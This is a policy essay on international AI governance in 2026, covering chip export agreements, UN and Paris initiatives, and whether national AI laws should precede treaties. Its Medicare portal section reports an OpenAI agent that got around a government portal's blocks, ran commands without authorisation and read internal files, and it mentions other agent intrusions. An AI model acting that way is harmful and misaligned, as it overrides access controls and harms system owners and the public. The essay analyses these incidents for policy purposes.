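Testing help and warnings would be relatively safe to share, but they give an agency little power over members that break the rules. If it withheld news of a software flaw to punish a country, attackers could take over computers there and use them against other countries. Controlling access to chips would give the agency much more power, since it could cut a country off without endangering others.

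None of this gives the United States much reason to join, because it already has chips, models and testers. In the nuclear bargain, countries with the technology wanted checks on countries without it and could offer technology in return, but in AI the countries with the most technology are also the ones that most need checking. The United States would need a different reason, such as reliable information about what Chinese developers are doing.

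### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is the most developed plan for using chips as the incentive. Its members would not export advanced chips in large quantities to states that failed the International AI Agency's standards. To qualify, a state would have to regulate frontier AI in line with those standards and keep track of its own advanced chips. A state that failed could try again later. The restrictions would cover less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so they would not affect ordinary phones and laptops.

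Countries that make chips would lose some sales. Belfield thinks they would accept this because they would not want to supply a "compute haven" where developers could escape regulation and build models that endangered everyone else.

The agreement would grow out of existing export controls in four phases:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and companies report every transfer to a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
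2. Suppliers keep a chain of custody, so that the last recorded holder is responsible if a chip goes missing. Auditors check a random sample.
3. Manufacturers build controls into the chips. One such control estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to answer a coded message. Another slows or stops the chip unless an outside party keeps renewing its permission to run.
4. Members withhold advanced chips from states outside the agency.

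Any such system gives excluded countries a reason to smuggle chips, make their own, or develop algorithms that need fewer of them. Belfield answers that export controls already give them that reason, and that smuggling has been small-scale so far.

The more serious objection is that the agreement would entrench the power of the countries that already control the chips. A certified country could buy chips, but Belfield does not describe any duty on suppliers to sell them, whereas the NPT contains at least a general promise of help. A Secure Chips Agreement could include a similar promise and give importing countries seats on the board that decides who is compliant. Without such terms, a country could pass every law the agency asked for and still lose its supply of chips over an unrelated dispute with the United States.

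The built-in controls would make importers even more dependent, because a foreign government or company might be able to shut down a data centre after the owner had paid for it. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, has instead asked for buyers to have an off switch, so that her government could cut off an AI system it had purchased, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*.

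Even close American allies can lose access to AI models. The UK AI Security Institute did, and did not regain it until October 2026. An international agency could lose access in the same way unless its founding treaty gave it a right to test models and barred any single government from suspending that right.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, a group of leaders formally asked UN members to "build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an international institution" that would be "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the full text of their statement, which Finland and Norway organised. The signatories also want companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before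 release, with enough access for independent evaluators. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.

The statement uses the word "explore", so the signatories have not committed to founding an institution. They do not say what it would verify, whom it would inspect or where the thresholds would lie, and they do not mention chips. They say that oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI, and they ask governments to ensure that every region has access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.

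Several news reports gave the number of signatory states as 22, but that is the number of people who signed. Finland's president and prime minister both did, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, which leaves 20 states:

- **Europe:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain
- **Asia, the Middle East and Oceania:** Australia, Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
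- **Africa and North America:** Canada, Kenya and South Africa

The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Poland did not sign at first, according to DCNews's summary of a Politico report. By the eve of the Bridgetown summit in November, the signatories had grown to 32 states and the Commission, according to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

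Most of the original signatories give up little by supporting inspections because they have few or no frontier developers to inspect. The four companies that reported containment failures in 2026 are all American, but the harm is spread more widely. Two days after signing, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files, according to The Indian Express.

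The original signatories also had little control over the supply of chips. Of the five places where the main suppliers are based, only the Netherlands signed. Without the other four, the signatories could found an institution but not enforce its rules with a chip embargo.

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, seems to have planned for American resistance. According to DCNews, he told Politico that he would prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody rejected the idea just because the UN was involved. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, suggested the G7 and the G20, which the United Kingdom will chair in 2027. Both are smaller than the UN and could move faster, but most countries do not belong to either.

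### Washington's objections

President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that his government would not accept any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

The Security Council discussed frontier AI the next day. The meeting was the Council's first specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including the loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France chaired it, and Altman, Delangue, Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addressed the members. Amodei proposed an agreement against using AI to develop biological weapons, common testing standards, stronger verification and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet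 Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one, Xinhua reported.

The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that nobody can govern a technology they do not understand, and that international bodies should help countries share best practices and build expertise at home. This is a reasonable argument for training officials first, but a weaker one against an agency, because an agency could help governments gain that understanding.

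Washington also has a commercial reason to refuse. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes a policy of spreading American chips, models and standards abroad, so that American practice becomes the world's standard without negotiation. An agency would give other governments a say in those standards. According to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*, Trump says the United States leads China "by a lot" and also sees regulation as a threat to that lead.

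The US position predates the incidents of 2026. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" at the Security Council in September 2025. In February 2026, the United States forced a vote on appointing the UN's scientific panel, which it called "a significant overreach". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that it lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. The panel only assesses research, so Washington has objected even to one of the mildest forms of international oversight.

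The United States has been more willing to sign non-binding statements. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios repeated that the country "totally" rejected global governance, according to Daily Tribune's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States then signed the summit's declaration, having refused to sign the one in Paris a year earlier. The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* reports that Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute saw the US signature as a bad sign for the declaration, which she called "another round of generic voluntary promises".

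The US position showed signs of a modest shift in the autumn. In late September, the United States agreed with China on a channel for AI incidents, and the White House accord followed days later. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined a meeting on AI security led by President Macron, and the administration planned to send a senior diplomat to Bridgetown. It had become more willing to discuss AI risks and exchange information about them, but it had not accepted an international body with authority over American companies.

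### China's position

China presents itself as the defender of countries that do not want to depend on American technology. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" and promoted open-source AI, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* (2026).

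In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. China has presented it mainly as a way to share technology and coordinate rules rather than to inspect members. A country that joined could hope to get Chinese models and technical help without admitting inspectors to its data centres. India obtained its reactor under a similar arrangement, Atoms for Peace without safeguards.

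American export controls give China a motive to support a different kind of agency, one that offered advanced chips in return for inspections. But they also give China a reason to distrust such an offer. Chinese officials would have to believe the United States would keep supplying chips after inspectors had seen China's most valuable facilities. A Secure Chips Agreement run by American allies would be especially hard for them to accept.

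The United States and China have made more progress with each other than through the UN. The Straits Times reported that before President Xi visited the White House on 24 September, officials had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The visit produced an incident channel and a regular dialogue, which Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

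The Center on International Cooperation calls the deal on incidents "narrow". Neither side has to admit inspectors or limit training. Both governments want the early warning the deal provides of accidents they might otherwise mistake for attacks. Other countries receive this warning only if one of the two passes it on.

### The Paris Call for AI Security

France did not sign the Finnish and Norwegian statement at first. Instead, on 9 November, Macron held a meeting of about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, which ended with the Paris Call for AI Security. Unlike the September statement, it includes promises from AI companies. Developers promise to publish what they know about their models' capabilities and risks, to let qualified outside experts evaluate the models, and to build in ways to shut them down, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas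 tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

The signatories also plan a common framework for evaluating models and a public collection of the results that are safe to publish. They will study whether to create a mechanism for international cooperation on incidents. These plans could supply, without a treaty, some of the testing capacity and safety information that an agency would offer. They could not offer much assurance, because the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out.

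Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call at its launch, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* (2026). All except France had already signed the September statement. The leaders of the United Kingdom and Japan attended the meeting but did not sign then. By late November, 17 states and 10 AI developers had endorsed the text, according to Head Topics. The companies involved include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, so the Paris Call covers developers whose own government wants no global regulator.

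British Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the expertise of the UK AI Security Institute and said he would make AI a priority of Britain's G20 presidency. According to Libnanews, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Both countries have safety institutes, so they can gain influence by lending their experts without first agreeing to an inspectorate.

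In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles before entering a market. Countries without chip factories could use this incentive, because they have customers that American and Chinese developers want. A small country that set this condition alone would probably lose access to the developers' services. The European Union could apply much more pressure, but dpa-AFX reported that no EU officials were on the list of participants in Paris.

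### Poorer countries and the Bridgetown summit

Developing countries often object that international AI talks start with others' priorities. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). When the General Assembly voted on the scientific panel, Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, and asked that they be fairly included in shaping AI governance.

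These countries have reason to worry about safety too. High-income countries have about 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to figures Gill cited before the summit. A company in Barbados or Sierra Leone could suffer the same kind of attack as Hugging Face and would have far less help. An agency that only inspected data centres would do little for such a company, since the dangerous models would probably be running elsewhere.

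The UN and Barbados tried to address both concerns at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, "a globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework" for managing AI risks, with "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of frontier models, according to UA.News.

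Gill said the framework would help countries build their own safety systems and would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, so it would not be an IAEA. Guterres asked for comparable assessments, common terms and shared lessons from serious incidents, but not a single model for every country, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Governments can accept this more easily than inspections, but those that most need independent oversight can also ignore it.

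Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges, to make the framework more attractive. Berliner Zeitung reported that the summit's closing statement named no donors, and the newspaper found no evidence of support from Washington or Beijing. Big technology companies spend far more than $3 billion a year on data centres, so the fund could not turn poorer countries into frontier developers. It could pay for testing laboratories, training and response teams, which would be more useful to most of those countries.

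When asked, Mottley also said that an AI laboratory should pay compensation if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados. The Paris Call's promise to clarify liability across borders is consistent with her view, but the bank would still need a court with jurisdiction over the laboratory, or a government willing to enforce the judgment.

### The next Secretary-General

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, eleven months before his own deadline for the framework. He says he will advise his successor to pay particular attention to controlling AI, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* (2026). The second Global Dialogue, due to meet in New York in 2027, could take up the framework. Its co-chair hopes it will be as inclusive as the first, which drew representatives from 170 countries, according to Donmez's *UN urges faster action to protect children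 from AI harm* (2026).

By early December, ten rounds of secret straw polls in the Security Council had produced no agreement on which of eight candidates should be the next Secretary-General, according to Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the latest poll with 11 votes in favour and 4 against. Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA and has direct experience of inspections, had 7 in favour and 8 against. Three of the votes against him came from permanent members, any of which can veto a candidate. The United States and China are both permanent members, so either can block a Secretary-General whose plans for AI it opposes.

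## Whether national laws should come first, wait or proceed in parallel

Guterres's framework will not be a treaty, even if governments finish it on time. Parliaments that want binding rules on AI have to decide what to do until governments agree on something stronger. They have four options:

- **National first:** countries pass their own AI laws and negotiate an agreement later, once they know which rules work.
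- **International first:** parliaments wait for a treaty, then pass the implementing legislation it requires.
- **Parallel but separate:** parliaments legislate while diplomats negotiate, and neither text refers to the other.
- **Parallel with legal links:** parliaments legislate during the negotiations, but their laws contain clauses that respond to what other countries do. A duty to test models might start out light and become stricter once certain other countries adopt it. A law might also let ministers replace a national testing standard with an international one without another vote.

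OpenAI, Belfield, and Trager and colleagues all want an international body, but none asks parliaments to wait for it. Belfield proposes that governments harmonise their national rules while still writing them, which is close to proceeding in parallel. The Secure Chips Agreement would add a legal link by making chip imports depend on those rules.

A treaty can also leave room for national laws to develop. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, proposes a framework convention, a treaty that sets out general duties and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. The paper recommends including specific duties from the start wherever states already agree, because many earlier framework conventions achieved little. Governments could sign the general part early and add a protocol on, say, incident reporting once their national laws were similar enough.

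### What happened with nuclear energy

Governments worked on national and international rules for nuclear energy at the same time, with very different results in the 1940s and the 1950s.

| Date | Event | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 14 June 1946 | The United States presents the Baruch Plan to the UN | International |
| 1 August 1946 | President Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act | National |
| 30 August 1954 | President Eisenhower signs a new Atomic Energy Act | National |
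| 29 July 1957 | The IAEA's Statute takes effect | International |
| 5 March 1970 | The NPT takes effect | International |

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 became law seven weeks after the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. It gave the US government a monopoly on fissionable material. It also banned the exchange of information about industrial uses of atomic energy with any other country until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The ban applied even to Britain and Canada, which had helped develop the bomb. Britain later built its own bomb and tested it in October 1952.

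Under the 1946 Act, Congress could lift the ban on sharing information once safeguards existed, and any part of the Act that conflicted with a later treaty would lapse. But the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, so neither condition was met, and the ban stayed in place for eight years. After the plan failed, the Act stopped the United States from cooperating more modestly with its allies, though it had not caused the Soviet rejection.

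When Eisenhower offered to share nuclear material in his speech of December 1953, American law did not allow it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 changed that. It let American companies own reactors under licence and sell them abroad if the buyer's government had signed an agreement with the United States promising not to use them for weapons. It also authorized the president to join an international body for peaceful nuclear cooperation. Diplomats were still negotiating the IAEA's Statute at the time, so national and international rules were developed in parallel, and the Act linked them.

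The United States signed the first of these agreements with Turkey in 1955. The agreements gave American officials the right to inspect what the United States had supplied, and in the 1960s the United States handed many of these inspections over to the IAEA. A national law therefore provided some of the checks for several years before an international agency took them on. But American exports contributed to India's 1974 nuclear explosion.

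A national law can therefore help or hinder an international agreement. An AI law that barred a country's safety institute from showing test results to foreign governments would repeat the mistake of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. A law that let the institute share results with governments that protected them properly would follow the example of the 1954 Act.

### The case for parallel tracks

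The argument for legislating during negotiations rests on four premises, and some are stronger than others.

Treaties take years to negotiate and bring into force. The IAEA's Statute took effect more than three and a half years after Eisenhower proposed the agency. Members of the World Health Organization began work on a pandemic agreement in December 2021 and adopted it in May 2025, leaving the rules on sharing pathogens for later. If an AI treaty also took three and a half years and passing national legislation then took two more, a country that waited for the treaty would have no binding rules for five and a half years, while one that started both at once could have its own rules after two.

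Governments can move faster after a disaster. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and a convention requiring states to report such accidents was in force by 27 October. But the convention covered only information sharing and gave nobody the right to inspect a reactor. Governments might agree on a similar treaty for AI incidents within months, while inspections of data centres would probably take years. National laws can also be slow. Australia learned of the OpenAI intrusion in September 2026 and does not plan to introduce its AI bill until 2027.

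**National law protects people even if the talks fail.** Most countries have no frontier developers, so their laws cannot stop a dangerous training run, but they can impose duties on foreign companies that have staff or customers in the country. Small countries have less leverage over these companies. A government can also do a lot without any foreign company's cooperation, such as securing its own websites and deciding which office handles reports of AI incidents.

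**An agency needs national regulators to work through.** Inspection and certification both build on a country's own regulation. These national institutions can follow a treaty, as many countries set up their nuclear accounting systems because they had joined the NPT. But finding qualified people takes time, which favours starting early. When the Australian government announced its AI regulator, Prins Ralson, who heads the Australian Computer Society, asked "Where are those people in the plan?", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A country that waits for a treaty before hiring anyone might be unable to carry out the treaty for years.

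Experience with national AI laws could improve an international treaty. The IAEA began with safeguards for research reactors and small power reactors, and added more as it learned. National regulators could likewise learn which reports are useful and which tests companies can easily pass even if their AI systems are unsafe.

But countries may learn different things and become attached to their own rules. Several governments chose compute thresholds of around 10²⁶ FLOP, which Belfield sees as a sign of convergence, but the EU's threshold for its strictest duties is ten times lower, at 10²⁵. Negotiators would have to settle the difference, although this should be easier than persuading a government to regulate training compute for the first time.

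### The case against

*The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) argues that if the United States accepts binding limits, its rivals will catch up or overtake it. It also predicts that governments will cheat on an agreement when their security or prosperity is at stake. The paper is about treaties, but the worry about rivals applies even more strongly to a national law, which does not bind the rivals.

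How much a law would slow a country down depends on what the law requires. Belfield expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what it costs to develop a frontier model, because a high compute threshold affects only a few companies, once or twice a year. That is plausible for reporting and testing, but not for a law that made a company hold back a finished model for six months, because the company could lose a large part of its lead. China has regulated generative AI since 2023, though its rules are largely about content, so American lawmakers would not be acting entirely alone.

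A company might move to a country with weaker rules. National Law Review's *The Perils of Premature AI Regulation* (2025) warns that early regulation could create new opportunities for this, and that AI leadership could shift abroad. A large data centre is hard to move, but a company can easily choose another country for its next one.

A strict national law is a particular risk for Australia. Its government wants companies to train models there because it thinks this would give it more "access and influence", Information Age reports. If the law drove them away, Australia would lose some of the leverage it needs to enforce it. It could reduce this risk by applying the same rules to any company that sells to Australians, wherever it trains its models. But companies could then withhold some models from Australia, as McBride and Thierer note several have done in Europe.

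The National Law Review article objects mainly to American states passing different AI laws, and asks for a single federal approach instead. The same reasoning favours an international standard over dozens of national ones. This doesn't mean every country should wait for that standard, but a national law written today should make it easy to adopt one later.

Separate national laws could lead to a lot of duplicate incident reporting. By October 2026, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. If each country required its own form and definition of an incident, the company's security staff would spend time on paperwork that they could have spent warning people. Linking the laws could prevent this. For example, Australia could accept reports filed in Canada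 if Canada accepted reports filed in Australia.

A country that has already restricted its own developers has less to offer in negotiations. The Nixon administration made a similar argument in 1970, when it asked Congress to pay for a missile defence system that it could agree to give up in arms talks with the Soviet Union.

The argument has some force for the United States and China, whose restraint other countries want. Barbados or Norway would lose no bargaining power by requiring companies to report incidents. Even the United States could keep most of its bargaining power by passing a law that became stricter only when China adopted an equivalent one.

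**Premature rules.** Legislators may write rules to fit today's technology and then be unable to change them. The National Law Review article argues that existing laws are hard to amend because some groups benefit from them and politicians do not want to admit a mistake. It also cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, which found that innovation in medical implants fell sharply when the companies supplying polymers for them faced a surge in liability risk. Strict liability for AI developers might similarly discourage other companies from building useful products on the developers' models.

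The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was premature. Congress passed it before any country had a nuclear power station and took eight years to replace it. Eight years is a very long time in AI, so parliaments could give a law an expiry date and let the regulator update technical details such as compute thresholds. They could also begin with duties that are likely to remain useful however the technology changes, such as reporting serious accidents.

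A weak national law could make voters and ministers think they had dealt with the problem and lose interest in a treaty. Australia shows that a government can make a similar mistake without passing a new law. Its national AI plan, published in December 2025, dropped earlier proposals for mandatory guardrails and relied on existing laws, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist at the University of Sydney, compared this approach to regulating drones with road rules. The government also created an AI Safety Institute with A$30 million in funding but no statutory powers. Six months after the plan was published, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website.

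The government still seems confident in its defences despite the intrusion. In November, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said Australians should have "an enormous sense of confidence" in the country's cybersecurity agencies. Yet officials did not know about the intrusion until OpenAI told them. A law could reduce false reassurance by requiring the regulator to publish what it has and has not been able to check.

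### Two games about a rival

Much of this disagreement is about what a rival country would do. Two simple games with invented numbers show why that matters. In each, two countries with the same choices and payoffs decide whether to regulate frontier AI. Higher payoffs are better.

In the first game, a country does best when its rival regulates and it does not:

| | Rival regulates | Rival does not regulate |
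|---|---|---|
| **Country regulates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Country does not regulate** | 4 | 1 |

If the rival regulates, the country gets 4 by staying unregulated and 3 by regulating. If the rival does not, those payoffs fall to 1 and 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country gains 1 by not regulating, whatever its rival does. Neither country therefore regulates, and both get 1 instead of the 3 they would have had if both had regulated.

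Trust does not help here, because even a country that is certain its rival will regulate does better by not regulating. A penalty does. If other countries impose a penalty *p* on any country that does not regulate, for instance by refusing to sell it chips, the bottom row becomes 4 − *p* and 1 − *p*. Regulating is better in both columns when:

3 > 4 − *p* and 0 > 1 − *p*

Both conditions hold when *p* is greater than 1. With a penalty of 1.5, the country gets 3 or 0 if it regulates and 2.5 or −0.5 if it does not.

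In the second game, the best result is for both countries to regulate:

| | Rival regulates | Rival does not regulate |
|---|---|---|
| **Country regulates** | 4 | 0 |
| **Country does not regulate** | 3 | 1 |

Now each country wants to do what the other does. Let *q* be the probability that the rival regulates. On average, the country gets 4*q* if it regulates and 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*, if it does not. It should regulate when:

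4*q* > 1 + 2*q*, or *q* > ½

Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each country needs assurance that the other will join in. Even a small penalty for not regulating helps. If the penalty is 0.5, a country should regulate when it thinks the chance that its rival will regulate is more than one in four.

### What the games imply for timing

In the assurance game, a country can safely go first. Once it has passed a law that its rival expects to last, the rival gets a payoff of 4 if it regulates and 3 if it doesn't, so it regulates too. Early national laws therefore make an agreement more likely.

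In the prisoner's dilemma, going first is a mistake unless there is a penalty. The rival sees that the first country has regulated and gets 4 by not regulating, which leaves the first country with 0. The first country can do better with a conditional law, which takes effect only when the rival has an equivalent one. The rival should then pass such a law, because it gets 3 if both countries are regulated and only 1 if neither is.

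This is the best argument for parallel tracks with legal links. It works only if each country can check that the other enforces its law, since a rival that passed a law and ignored it would still get 4. Each country must also believe the other will not repeal its law a year later.

Which game best describes AI regulation depends on the rule being considered. McBride and Thierer describe something like the prisoner's dilemma, in which rivals exploit American restraint. This reasonably describes the United States and China deciding whether to limit their models' capabilities, since each might hope to gain a lasting advantage while the other held back. Belfield describes something closer to an assurance game, in which governments want to regulate frontier AI and mainly need to know that others are not undercutting them.

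Governments' beliefs about the danger could turn one game into the other. If they came to think that a country racing ahead alone would probably lose control of its own systems, the payoff of 4 in the first game might fall to 2, and a country whose rival regulated would do better to regulate too. Evidence about loss of control could therefore help an agreement as much as a penalty would.

Neither game fits incident reporting well, because a country gains from knowing about accidents on its territory whatever its rival does. The burden on companies also seems small. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Parliaments therefore have little reason to wait for other countries before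 passing such a law. Limits on training, however, are expensive, so the leading countries would probably accept them only with a conditional law or a penalty. They should negotiate these limits while they draft their own legislation.

### The Medicare portal

The intrusion that Australia's prime minister disclosed in September shows what national and international law could each have changed. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent with fewer safeguards than the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it tried the Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the government agency that administers the country's public health insurance. The portal blocked some of its requests, and the agent found a way around the blocks.

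According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent then made the server carry out its instructions without a password, read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that researchers normally use the portal for aggregate statistics and that Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

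The delay in reporting the intrusion was more serious than the damage it caused. OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, it emailed a Services Australia inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff opened the message the next afternoon, confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard about the intrusion on 19 September.

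| Delay | Days | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the intrusion until OpenAI recorded it | Up to 54 | A duty to monitor agents while they are running |
| From then until OpenAI told Services Australia | At least 29 | A legal deadline for reporting |
| From then until the prime minister's office knew | 9 | A single government contact for AI incidents |

**Existing Australian law** already banned the break-in but did not help much. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* notes that Australia's cybercrime law prohibits computer intrusions. But by November, the Australian Federal Police had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. OpenAI could also decide for itself whether to tell the government.

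A new Australian law could have removed most of the 29-day delay. With a three-day deadline, for example, Services Australia would have heard about the breach by 15 August. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted more facts, and that it should have reported what it knew sooner. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. A reporting law would therefore have depended on OpenAI finding the intrusion itself, and a deadline that starts at discovery gives a company no reason to look harder for intrusions.

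Australia has not yet created such a duty. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory reporting on 10 November, but the review he was responding to, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), recommends only that the government "consider" it. The review also suggests exploring legal protection for developers that report incidents and near misses. Such protection could matter as much as the deadline, since a company that expects prosecution may be slower to look for its own mistakes.

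The government is also considering requiring companies to maintain security controls throughout development and to allow independent evaluation of their models. Under another proposal, a company would commit a "failure to prevent" offence if its model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop. These measures might have made OpenAI supervise its agent more closely. But Australian inspectors could not easily enter an American laboratory, and Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June intrusion would have broken the proposed laws.

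The government itself caused the nine-day delay. Services Australia classed the incident as low-impact, and its staff were concentrating on the vulnerability when an adviser asked whether anyone had told the AI Safety Institute. Australia could solve this without another government's permission by naming one office to receive such reports around the clock.

**An American law** would have had the best chance of preventing the June intrusion, because OpenAI is based in the United States. It could have required the company to keep experimental agents off outside networks, or at least to have someone monitor them there. Such a law would have protected people in every country the agents could reach. If monitoring had caught the intrusion the day it happened, OpenAI would also have had a warning before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

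An international agreement could have given Australia a right to be told. A convention like the one that followed Chernobyl would have obliged the US government to notify Australia. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September would not have done this, because Australia is not part of it. An inspectorate that counted chips would not have helped either, because a single agent looking up health statistics uses very little computing power.

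If Australia had put international law first, it would have had no reporting rule in June, because no AI treaty of this kind existed then. If it had put national law first, it could have set a reporting deadline for OpenAI, but it would have had no control over how the company ran its tests. With parallel but separate tracks, Australia and the United States might each have had a reporting law, but American officials would have had no duty to pass a report on to Australia. A legal link between the two could have created that duty, for example through an American law requiring regulators to forward any report about a foreign victim to the victim's country if that country did the same for Americans. Even then, the US government could have warned Australia only after hearing from OpenAI, so a treaty would have needed an American law that made the company report.

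## How national law makes an international promise credible

Suppose the United States promised to warn Australia whenever an American AI agent broke into an Australian computer. The promise would be a credible commitment if it were damaging or difficult for the United States to break, because Australia would then have more to rely on than the good faith of the officials who made it. A national law can make such a promise harder to break or the consequences of breaking it worse, though one American law weakened a treaty.

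### Two kinds of cost

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to convince other governments that they mean what they say. They can sink costs by spending money that they can't recover whatever they do next, for example on mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by creating a penalty that they will face only if they back down, such as the anger of voters. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this carries a greater risk of war. The idea that a state can gain credibility by limiting its own options goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling in the 1950s, as Reiter recounts in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (2025).

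Money a government has already spent is weak evidence that it will keep a promise to regulate AI. In one of the games described earlier, a government most wants both countries to regulate. In the other, it most wants to stay unregulated while its rival regulates. Either kind of government gets 4 instead of 1 if it persuades the rival to regulate, so either would spend up to 3 on an impressive new regulator to do so, and the rival can't tell from the spending which kind it faces. A penalty for breaking the promise works better, because only a government that means to cheat expects to incur it, and a penalty above 1 is enough to deter that government.

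*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) finds the same weakness in a harder case, in which the United States tries to convince its adversaries that it would never use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Even an aggressive government would accept losses up front to be left alone until it had the AI. Tying its hands, so that it would be penalized for breaking the promise, might also fail, because the gain could exceed any penalty and a later government might want different things. Governments have much less to gain from breaking promises to test models and report incidents, so ordinary penalties are more likely to work.

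Some experimental evidence also suggests that observers discount sunk costs. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) reports three controlled experiments in which some participants could pay to show their resolve. Those assigned high resolve were more likely to pay, but observers did not give way as the payers had expected.

### What a statute adds

A statute creates both sunk and recurring costs. Parliament pays to set up a regulator, and companies pay for compliance systems. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, counts licensing and registration requirements for AI among sunk costs. Parliament must also fund the regulator every year, so a budget cut is an early sign that the government has lost interest.

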